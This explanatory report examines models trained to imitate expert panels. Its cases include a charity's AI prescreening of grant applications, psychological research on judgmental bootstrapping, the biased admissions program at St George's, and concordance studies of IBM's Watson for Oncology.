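# Training a cheap model to stand in for the judgment of an expert panel, committee or vote

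## What it means to copy a panel's judgment

Universities, hospitals, research funders and online communities leave some decisions to a group, such as an admissions committee, a board of doctors, a jury of experts or a body of voters. People trust these decisions because the group has looked at the case and argued about it, which takes time. Since the 1970s, various institutions have tried to save some of that time by training a model on the group's past decisions and using the model's predictions in place of new decisions. In this report, the group is called the panel and the model is called the surrogate.

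### A committee with 10,000 applications

Suppose a grants committee receives 10,000 applications and has time to read 100. It picks the 100 at random, discusses them, and writes down a decision on each. Its staff train a model on those 100 applications and decisions. The model then scores the remaining 9,900, and the committee acts on the scores.

The committee is the panel here, and the applications are the cases. The model may be given much less information than the committee had, such as the text of the application without the committee's discussion or a member's knowledge of the field. The recorded decisions also leave out information, since "reject" doesn't include the reasons or how close the vote was. Training adjusts the model until its outputs on the 100 cases are close to the committee's decisions. The surrogate might then reject applications outright, rank them, or only flag the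 ones that somebody should look at again. In a spot check, the committee reads a few of the other 9,900 applications itself and compares its decisions with the surrogate's. Spot checks can be used to test a surrogate, choose between rival ones or supply corrections. Those used for testing have to come from outside the training set, because a model can memorise the 100 decisions and still do badly on new applications.

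A hundred decisions is not many. If the committee funds 7% of what it reads, the model has seven successful applications to learn from.

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system in use at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity. Its health research call draws 500 to 700 applications a year. Around 200 outside reviewers score them from 1 to 8, about 80 applicants go on to interviews, and in the latest edition 6.7% won funding. The foundation trained three language models on the full texts of earlier applications and their review scores. Each model sorts a new application into a bottom, middle or top class, and the system flags it for removal only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at every flagged application,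 and either can put it back. In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 applications. The former committee members put 35 back, and the other 63 left the competition.

So this surrogate makes only part of the decision. The human review is also lighter than a real panel decision, and the readers know that the models have flagged what they are reading. Some of them worried that knowing this would sway them.

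### What the surrogate is supposed to match

A surrogate's output might match the decision the panel would reach with its usual habits and shortage of time. It might instead match the decision the panel would reach with another day and more evidence, or the best decision (or, on a question of fact, the true answer). People easily confuse these three, and training on recorded decisions only teaches the surrogate to match the first.

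Suppose a group with a sound plan for a cheap sepsis test submits an application in clumsy English. The committee has always marked down clumsy English without meaning to. The model has learned this pattern from the recorded decisions, so it correctly predicts that the committee would reject the application. With more time, the committee might have worked through the prose and found the plan. If the test would have saved lives at a low price, rejecting the application was a mistake whatever the committee thought. An ordinary spot check won't reveal the mistake, because the committee does the checking and would reject the application too.

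Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, writing about research funding, cite a warning from earlier work that a high correlation with past reviews may mainly show that an algorithm repeats the reviewers' biases, such as those about prose style. They checked the foundation's historical evaluations and found no systematic bias.

The foundation's figures also show that a quicker judgment can differ from a slower one. In the 2020 edition, applications moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote reviews and the interviews, so a model that reproduced the remote ranking perfectly would still have missed the interviewers' ranking by that much. The interviews also bring in new evidence, so deliberation alone does not explain the shift. In 2022 the foundation ran the models without acting on their results, and they flagged 116 of 546 applications. Two readers independently confirmed one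 of these for removal. It looked unlike the projects that usually succeed in the call and had drawn mixed remote reviews, partly because its likely impact seemed too local, but the foundation funded it after the interview panel saw it.

Knowing the truth may not help to predict a panel's answers unless it is combined with some knowledge of how people answer. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers how probable it was that various political statements were true, then tried to predict their answers. One baseline had access to the truth and predicted that everybody would give the right answer with full confidence. Its mean squared error was 0.242, worse than the 0.137 from always predicting 50%. Much of this error arose because people hedge, and those who lean the right way still say 70%. A second baseline,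 which combined the truth with the average answer people give to true and false statements, reduced the error to 0.112.

A model can't be trained directly on the quality of grant proposals instead of a panel's judgments, because there is no gold standard for quality, as Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. Judging funded projects by their results would give low scores to reasonable ideas that failed through bad luck, such as a vaccine with unforeseeable side effects. Rejected projects usually have no results to judge.

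A panel's decision depends partly on who reads the application, which limits how well any surrogate can match it. Across the 2,267 British applications in that study, the scores of two reviewers of the same application had an average correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For members of the funding panels, the correlation was 0.38, and they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own.

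### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of a surrogate is agreement, the share of cases on which it and the panel reach the same decision. Agreement can make a surrogate look much better than it is. Suppose the committee rejects 10 of 100 applications in a first screening, and the surrogate also rejects 10, but only 5 of them are the same ones. The two agree on 90% of the applications, even though the surrogate missed half of the committee's rejections.

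| | Panel passes | Panel rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Surrogate rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The surrogate and the panel agree on 85 + 5 = 90 cases, so agreement is 90%. But a surrogate that passed every application without reading any of them would also score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls it the best-known measure of agreement with a correction for chance. The formula is

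kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two parties would agree if each kept its rejection rate but picked at random. Both would pass an application with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. The surrogate that passes everything has a chance agreement of 0.90, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

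Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions, including one that treats chance as if each party tossed a fair coin. Under that definition, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa for the same table rises to 0.80. Cohen's version, which uses each party's own rates, is the usual one, but a kappa reported without its definition is worth checking.

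Kappa also gives both kinds of error equal weight, though users rarely consider them equally bad. At "la Caixa", wrongly removing a good application is much worse than sending a weak one on to review. The table is therefore more useful than any single number. Half of the surrogate's rejections are applications that the panel would have passed. If the other 9,900 applications followed the same pattern, the surrogate would wrongly reject about 495 of them.

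### How this differs from distilling a neural network

Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they train a small neural network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The teacher is often already a kind of panel, an ensemble of models whose predictions the engineers average. *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021) describes an early success from 2006, in which Buciluă and colleagues trained a network that performed about as well as the ensemble it imitated while being, in their words, "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster".

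Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name. They first worked with images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's outputs, it made 74. Most of the gain came from soft targets, the probabilities the large network gives for every digit. From these, the smaller network can learn that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7. In one test they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training set. After they raised its general tendency to answer "3" (by an amount tuned on the test images), it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images.

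A grants committee usually records one word per application, which carries less information than a teacher network's soft targets. Vote counts or scores from 1 to 8 would recover part of that information. A teacher network can also label a million more cases with little computation and will normally give the same answer if asked twice, whereas a committee is tired after 100 and might split differently next week. The student normally receives the same input as its teacher, but a surrogate often doesn't receive everything the committee saw. Thelwall and colleagues, for example, could give their models only two sections of each application.

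The aims also differ, because engineers mostly want the student to be accurate on new data and have correct answers to test it against. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes this accuracy from fidelity, the student's ability to match the teacher. It finds that students often predict quite differently from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly, and that the mismatch sometimes goes along with better accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation in language models between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

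A funder can't ignore that as easily as an engineer can, since applicants accept the surrogate's decisions because of the committee's reputation. When the surrogate's choices differ from the committee's, they may be better or worse, and without correct answers the funder has little way to tell which. The success of distillation is therefore weak evidence that a model can faithfully copy a panel.

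### What people hope to gain

The obvious reason to copy a panel's judgment with a model is to save money. Selection costs the "la Caixa" programme about 3% of the funding it awards, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite an estimate that the time researchers spend on peer review in the United States, Britain and China is worth over $2 billion a year. The workload is also growing. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, although the council had also widened eligibility.

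Funders care about speed as much as cost. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, UKRI will begin its work on AI-assisted assessment by comparing AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes such a backtest on more than 200 applications. The AI did as well as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals the organisation went on to fund, and it delivered some expert-style insights four months sooner. The organisation calls its funding decisions its best signal of quality. They may be, but they are still the panel's decisions and don't measure which projects were best.

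A fixed model can also give the same application the same score every time, which human reviewers may not. Language models need some work to be this consistent because their scores vary from run to run, so Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten runs per application. Consistency also has a drawback, because one surrogate can repeat the same quirk across all 9,900 applications, whereas the quirks of 200 reviewers partly cancel out.

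The savings so far are modest where people still check the results. The "la Caixa" models spared reviewers 63 of the 493 applications, or 13%, but two people first had to look at all 98 flagged ones. Many of the foundation's evaluators doubted that the process was worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery after the initial screening.

The value of a surrogate depends on which kinds of case its users can trust it with, how many spot checks they need before trusting it, and which decisions they leave to the panel. It also depends on how its errors affect later models. The foundation plans to retrain its models every year, and it expects to use the applications they helped remove as examples of weak ones. If the system removed a good application by mistake, the next model would then learn to reject others like it, creating a feedback loop.

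## University admissions committees: Oregon, St George's and Texas

In the spring of 1969, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated the graduate students their department had admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 5 for an outstanding student to 1 for one who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist in the department, collected ratings of 111 students, typically from five or six faculty members each, and compared them with what the department had known about the students when it admitted them. He published the comparison in 1971 and discussed it again in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

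Dawes's formula used three numbers from each application: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standard test for graduate applicants), the undergraduate grade average, and a mark from 1 to 6 for how selective the student's college was. He used multiple regression to find the weights that made the weighted sum of these numbers correlate as highly as possible with the faculty's later ratings. Because regression can also fit accidents in the data, he took the weights from one half of the sample and tested them on the other, where the correlation was 0.38. The admissions committee's ratings from before admission correlated only 0.19 with the later ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the later ratings that each accounts for, about 14% for the formula and 4% for the committee.

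The comparison is less reliable than it looks from the two numbers. The committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's correlation. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.6. The ratings also cover only people the committee admitted, and nobody knows how the others would have done. On the other hand, the committee had seen much more of each application than three numbers, which ought to have helped it.

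Dawes fitted this formula to the students' later ratings, not the committee's, so it wasn't a surrogate. He also fitted a formula to the committee's own ratings, to predict how the committee would rate an applicant. Its predictions correlated 0.25 with later success, slightly better than the committee's own ratings did.

### The model against the judge

A model trained only on experts' judgments can be more accurate than the experts, odd as that seems. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics. The idea dates back to at least 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using linear formulas to work out what was on a corn judge's mind.

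Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested bootstrapping on a much larger scale than the Oregon study. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. They judged how likely each patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (disturbed but still in touch with it). The patients' actual diagnoses served as the right answers. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression of that psychologist's judgments on the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses, and then used the regression's predictions in place of the judgments.

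On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions 0.31. The gain was small but very consistent. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on, and none of the other four fell short by more than about 0.01. Goldberg had built and tested these models on the same patients, so he also built models from about 86 patients and tested them on the remaining 775. These were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

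Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician gets bored, tired or ill, and so judges the same case differently on different days. This random variation can only lower accuracy. A regression fitted to hundreds of the clinician's judgments averages it out and estimates the weight the clinician usually gives each score.

If that is right, modelling should help less when the judgments being copied are already averages, because averaging also evens out bad days. Goldberg's data support this. He averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists on each patient into a "composite judge", which scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist and the typical model. A model of the composite scored 0.33, so modelling didn't improve on the group's judgment as it had on the individuals'.

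This matters for anyone copying a panel, because a panel is already a kind of composite. The parallel isn't exact, since Goldberg's psychologists never discussed the cases. The surrogate's advantage over a panel is then mostly its lower price. Goldberg similarly argued that where 29 psychologists can't look at every patient, a model of their average judgment is still better than one of them chosen at random.

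### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964 shows when a model of a judge will predict an outcome more accurately than the judge. It comes from a tradition that the psychologist Egon Brunswik started, in which a person sees an outcome, such as success in graduate school, only through a set of cues, such as test scores and grades, as if through a lens.

Run two regressions on the same cases, one predicting the outcome from the cues and the other predicting the judge's ratings from the cues. Then

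r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

where

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome;
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the first regression's predictions of it, or how predictable the outcome is from a weighted sum of the cues (the "e" stands for environment);
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the second regression's predictions of them, or how predictable the judge is (the "s" stands for subject);
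- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is high when the judge weights the cues in a way that suits the outcome;
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

The derivation starts by scaling the outcome and the ratings to a standard deviation of 1. Regression on the cues splits each into a predicted part and a leftover part. The predicted parts have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the leftovers have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). A regression's leftovers never correlate with the cues that went into it, so the predicted part of one can't correlate with the leftover part of the other. The correlation between the outcome and the ratings therefore has only the equation's two terms, one from the predicted parts and one from the leftovers.

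The model of the judge keeps the predicted part of the ratings and discards the rest. It is perfectly predictable, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G·Re.

For example, a judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, while the model of that judge scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model scores higher because it drops the part of the judge's ratings that the cues didn't predict, which was useless in this case.

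If C is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.21, which raises the judge to 0.72 as well. The model loses its advantage because the judge's departures from the formula now carry real information. A professor on the committee may know that a certain referee almost never praises anyone, so a lukewarm letter from that referee is a good sign. The model leaves out this knowledge along with the effects of bad moods. C can also be positive when a judge uses the listed cues in a valid way that a weighted sum can't express.

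Goldberg's figures fit the first situation better. His typical psychologist had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. For the composite judge, Rs rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13. Averaging removed most of the noise and kept a little more of what the psychologists knew beyond the formula, so a model could not improve on the composite judge.

A low Rs, though, may mean that the judge is erratic, or that the judge is responding steadily to something missing from the cues. The regression doesn't show which, and C helps only if the outcomes are known, which they often aren't when an institution is copying a panel.

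### How often the model wins

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled 78 papers that used the lens model, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. The models were more accurate on average no matter how the tasks and judges were grouped.

The averages behind this were G = 0.81, Re = 0.79, Rs = 0.80 and C = 0.05. The low C needs some care because many of the experiments didn't report it, and Karelaia and Hogarth set the missing values to 0. That was reasonable given how the experimenters had constructed their tasks, which often left nothing for an expert to know beyond the cues. Only 48 of the 259 tasks came from field studies. C averaged 0.17 among judges classed as experts and 0.03 among novices. A C of 0.17 would raise the judge's accuracy in the worked example from 0.50 to about 0.58,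 still well below the model's 0.72.

As the equation suggests, the model's advantage in their regressions was larger where the outcome was predictable and the judge erratic, and smaller where C was high. It was also smaller where judges had more expertise and where they had to find the cues for themselves, as an admissions committee does when it reads essays and letters. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, and they say that only new cases can properly test it.

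Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Across 35 studies, the models again did better overall. They list the gain for the Oregon committee as 0.06. Some judges did beat their models, including clinical experts who estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests (by 0.14 and 0.17) and managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed (by 0.08). The review found no clear evidence that the gain depended on expertise, which is slightly at odds with Karelaia and Hogarth's result.

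A university vice-president once told Dawes that his research only proved he had used poor judges. That is a fair objection to any single study, and the Oregon committee's data on 23 students can't rule it out. Goldberg's data provide some evidence against it. Only 5 of his 29 psychologists beat a formula that gave every scale equal weight, and none beat a regression trained on the diagnoses.

### Does the copy contain any expertise?

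In 1971 Dawes, much like Goldberg, explained bootstrapping by saying that the committee followed sound principles unevenly and the model extracted those principles. Dawes (1972) quoted this explanation and added "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

A simple experiment had changed his mind. He asked a research assistant to build linear models with random weights, 10,000 for each set of data. Each weight had the right sign, so a higher grade always counted in an applicant's favour, but its size was random. If copying a judge works by capturing the judge's expertise, the copies should easily beat these random models.

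| Correlation with the outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
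| Later faculty ratings, Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random models did about as well as the copies in the first two rows and clearly better in the last two. Equal weights beat both throughout. In three of the four rows they even beat the regression trained on outcomes, because the samples were too small to pin down the best weights. (The regression figures are for cases outside the training half.)

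The reason is that weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate with one another. If two cues, X and Y, are unrelated, a formula that counts X twice and Y once will correlate 0.80 with a formula that does the reverse. The correlation is higher if the cues tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do. In the lens model, almost any sensible set of weights therefore gives a fairly high G. So a copy that predicts better than its judge may only confirm that linear formulas are good at this kind of task. It doesn't prove that the formula has captured anything special about the judge.

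The Oregon row looks even worse for the committee. The best possible weights, fitted to all the students at once, gave a correlation of 0.54. Dividing each figure by 0.54 gives a G of about 0.46 for the copy of the committee, 0.72 for random weights and 0.89 for equal weights. These values are rough because the committee's records were so patchy. Besides being inconsistent, the committee seems to have weighted the three numbers in a way that predicted later success less well than random weights did. A model trained on its ratings could not correct that.

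In Dawes's view, the experts contributed by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. He cited a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. Specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded nine features of each and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the nine features did predict survival. The regression needed the survival times as training data, however. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, a model of the specialists' overall ratings does no better than the specialists.

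The results that made formulas famous in psychology mostly come from formulas trained on outcomes rather than on a panel's decisions, so they give only limited support for using a formula to copy a panel.

A linear model can also seem to copy a judge more faithfully than it does. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer to simulate 11 decision-makers, each judging imaginary applicants on three cues. Five of the programs followed rules that members of a real admissions committee said they used. One rule was to reject any applicant with a single weakness. Another was to add up signs of strength and not reject an applicant for a weakness. Rorer then fitted ordinary linear models to the computer's decisions, as if he didn't know the rules.

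The linear models fitted most of the rules closely. Even a rule that multiplied the cues together correlated 0.88 with its linear copy. The fit was poorer for rules that used the cues one at a time and stopped at the first clear signal. A linear model would fail if one cue reversed the meaning of another, for instance if a committee preferred high grades from rich applicants and low grades from poor ones.

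This is convenient for anyone who only wants a high correlation, but the rules differ most on applicants who are excellent in everything except one respect, whom the first rule rejects and the second admits. Such applicants may be too rare to affect the correlation much, and a committee is probably most useful for judging them.

### From experiment to admissions office

The Oregon department used its formula only for initial screening. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee had considered and rejected, and none of those it had accepted.

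Before the department relied on the cut-off, Dawes tested it on the next year's applicants. He told the other committee members that they would see only files above the cut-off, but he also included any file below it that seemed to him to have some particular strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. According to Dawes and colleagues, for every applicant below the cut-off with some special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one.

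This spot check has an advantage over the "la Caixa" Foundation's review of flagged applications, because the committee didn't know which files the formula would have removed. Dawes also looked for mistakes where they seemed most likely. But he picked the files himself, so his colleagues would never have seen a strength that he overlooked. And the test could only show whether the cut-off would change the committee's choices, not whether those choices were good.

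Goldberg later had the department tell prospective applicants about a version of the formula. They could add their average GRE score to 100 times their grade average. The department told them the total below which there was no point in applying, and the chances of admission at various totals above it. Some people called this dehumanising, but the department thought it was more honest than taking a $25 fee from applicants who had no hope of admission. Its income from fees fell as a result. By 1979 Dawes knew of four American universities that used a linear model to help select applicants. At all four, people made the final choice among applicants above the cut-off.

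### St George's: copying a bias

In the 1970s, staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a computer program to do the first sift of applications, which decided who got an interview. They studied how the school's selectors graded applicants and adjusted the program until its grades closely matched the selectors'.

The selectors had been giving lower grades to women and to applicants with non-European names, and the program did the same. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law, found that the school had discriminated. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) discussed the case in the *British Medical Journal* that March. In 1986 Collier and Burke had already published a paper in *Medical Education* on racial and sexual discrimination in student selection at London medical schools.

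The psychologists had seen the general danger well before this. In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser make the usual case for replacing judges with a formula, which is that it removes fluctuations in their standards and, if it is trained on several judges, their individual quirks. They then warn that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the formula will reproduce it. Dawes attached a similar condition to his 1971 explanation. The model would recover valid principles as long as the committee's departures from them were not systematically related to the cues.

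In an invented example, selectors mark applications out of 100, and the mark for the same file varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. They also take an average of 3 points off for a foreign-sounding name, perhaps without knowing it. The penalty can't be detected in any one file, because 3 points is well within a selector's normal variation. But a regression on 1,000 past files with such names and 1,000 without would estimate it to within about a point either way, if the other cues account for the rest of the marks. More files would make the estimate more precise, because the random variation averages out while the penalty stays in the formula.

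Suppose two applicants both deserve a mark of 61 and the cut-off for an interview is 60. With the selectors, the applicant with the English-sounding name has a 54% chance of an interview, and the other, whose expected mark is 58, has a 42% chance. With the surrogate, the first always gets an interview and the second never does, however often they apply. Across a large pool, the penalised group may lose a similar number of places under either method. But the selectors spread that loss over many applicants, some of whom get an interview anyway, whereas the surrogate rejects every penalised applicant who deserves a mark less than 3 points above the cut-off.

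Checking the program against the selectors could not have exposed this, just as it could not with the grants committee that marked down clumsy English, because high agreement with a panel is little evidence that the panel judges well. Dawes and colleagues describe a parole board in Pennsylvania whose decision differed from its interviewer's recommendation in only one of 743 cases. A surrogate that repeated the interviewer's recommendation would have agreed with the board almost perfectly. Yet the interviewers' ratings of the prisoners barely correlated with who failed on parole over the following year (0.06 at most).

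Even so, bias is easier to examine in a program than in a committee, because the program's weights can be read, while a committee's bias is spread over years of separate decisions, each with a plausible reason. Anyone with access to the program can also enter the same application twice under different names and compare the grades. This takes a minute and doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. Running the same experiment on a committee requires many files and some deception.

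Removing the names would not have fully removed the bias. Suppose the invented selectors' surrogate never sees a name but does see which school each applicant attended. At one school 60% of applicants belong to the penalised group, and elsewhere 10% do. The regression will then shift part of the penalty onto that school, subtracting about 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.5 points from the score of everyone who went there, whatever their name.

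### Texas: deciding how closely to read

Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen built GRADE for the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. It had a more limited role than the program at St George's. They trained a statistical model on earlier applications to the department's doctoral programme and the committee's decisions on them. The model estimated the probability that the committee would admit a new applicant, and the department used this estimate to decide how much reading a file needed. A reviewer could quickly check files with a very high or very low probability, while those in between got a full review.

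The department dropped GRADE in 2020, saying the system had become hard to maintain. Critics objected instead that a model of past admissions would carry past prejudice into new decisions. Its defenders said GRADE never admitted or rejected anybody and a person still looked at every file.

That is a real difference from St George's, but it answers only part of the complaint. If the old committee had undervalued some kind of applicant, the model would give such people low scores, and the reviewers who were supposed to catch its mistakes would then give them a quick check instead of a full review. The reviewers also knew the score, which could sway them, as some of the "la Caixa" readers had feared.

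People who can see a formula's output don't necessarily improve on it. Dawes and colleagues cite a few studies in which people were given a formula's prediction or a simple rule, were free to depart from it, and did worse than the formula or rule would have done alone. In one study, the rule picked baseball's most valuable player correctly 70% of the time, and people who knew a lot about baseball did worse with it than people who didn't, apparently because they overruled it more often. In those studies, though, the formula or rule had a known record of predicting real outcomes. GRADE was trained on a committee's past decisions, which couldn't show whether a reviewer who overruled it was making a mistake or correcting one.

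## Hospital tumour boards: Watson for Oncology and language models

The programs at St George's and Texas each copied the judgment of the institution that used them. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, copied doctors at one hospital in New York, but by 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals worldwide as users. Many had their own specialists, so researchers could compare the program's advice with that of a panel that had not helped train it.

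In cancer care the panel is called a tumour board, or multidisciplinary team. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual members as specialists in surgery, cancer drugs, radiotherapy, pathology (the study of tissue samples) and radiology (the reading of scans). They review a patient's file together and decide whether to operate, which drugs to give and in what order, whether to add radiotherapy, and sometimes whether to stop aiming for a cure.

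This takes a lot of expensive time. At Manipal Hospitals in India, about 20 doctors study their cases for a week and then spend an hour discussing them, according to a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, reprinted in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. S. P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, said that for every case the board discusses there are five it can't get to. Board members also get tired. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a badly organised meeting may leave patients worse off than no meeting.

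### How IBM trained Watson

IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2012. For each type of cancer, doctors there told IBM's engineers how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. The finished program sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Its recommendations came only from the training that the New York doctors gave it, but it also displayed relevant medical articles, which led some users to think that the advice came from the world's research literature. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

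STAT's reporters sat in on a session where three oncologists and five engineers were training Watson on bladder cancer. The group discussed what it should recommend when the cancer had persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the radiation oncologist said that no randomised trial could settle the matter. They still had to give Watson an answer. A "recommended" label could therefore reflect either strong trial evidence or the leanings of a few people.

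STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented in the summer of 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The training cases numbered from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Hospitals that thought they were buying a famous cancer centre's consensus were therefore often getting the preferences of one or two of its doctors, whose personal quirks don't average out as they did across Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

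Memorial Sloan Kettering had a reasonable defence of the invented cases. Standards of care change quickly, so a program trained on old records will learn old treatments. Invented cases can also cover options that few past patients received. But whoever writes an invented case also decides which facts matter, and real files have many gaps and complications that the writer would not think to include.

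The slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and that no real patient received the advice. The documents mention no harm to patients. IBM said it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and had added national guidelines for several cancers.

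The business didn't last. In 2022 IBM spun off Watson Health as a separate company, Merative, under the ownership of a private equity firm.

### The concordance studies

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured agreement, which doctors call concordance. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), covered 638 breast cancer cases that the Manipal board had decided between 2014 and 2016. The researchers ran all of them through Watson in 2016 and reported 93% agreement.

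Some of the board's decisions were two years old by then, and treatments had changed, so the board reviewed every case on which it had disagreed with Watson, without knowing the program's answer. It did not review the cases on which they had agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, report second-hand that the rate before the review was 77%. If that is right, about 100 of some 147 disagreements disappeared. If the board had also reviewed the 491 agreed cases and moved away from Watson's answer on just 5% of them, agreement would have ended at 89%.

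Several of the study's authors worked for IBM, including Norden, whose slides described IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". STAT's account doesn't identify those studies.

The definition of agreement was also generous. The Manipal study, like most of the others, counted a case as concordant if the board's choice was listed as either "recommended" or "for consideration". Under that definition, a program that listed every known treatment "for consideration" would always agree with the board. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled seven studies with full data on 1,738 patients. The board's treatment was "recommended" for 55% of them and "for consideration" for another 29%. Watson advised against it for 10%, and the system didn't include it for the remaining 6%. The combined 84% is somewhat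 reassuring for a doctor who wants a list of options, but replacing the board requires one answer per patient, which makes 55% the more relevant figure for that purpose.

Zhou and colleagues also broke agreement down by cancer type and stage, using the generous definition. Stage IV means the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body.

| Cancer | Patients | Agreement, stages I–III | Agreement, stage IV |
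| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 890 | 91% | 82% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91% | 75% |
| Stomach | 107 | 69% | 42% |
| Lung | 374 | 63% | 91% |

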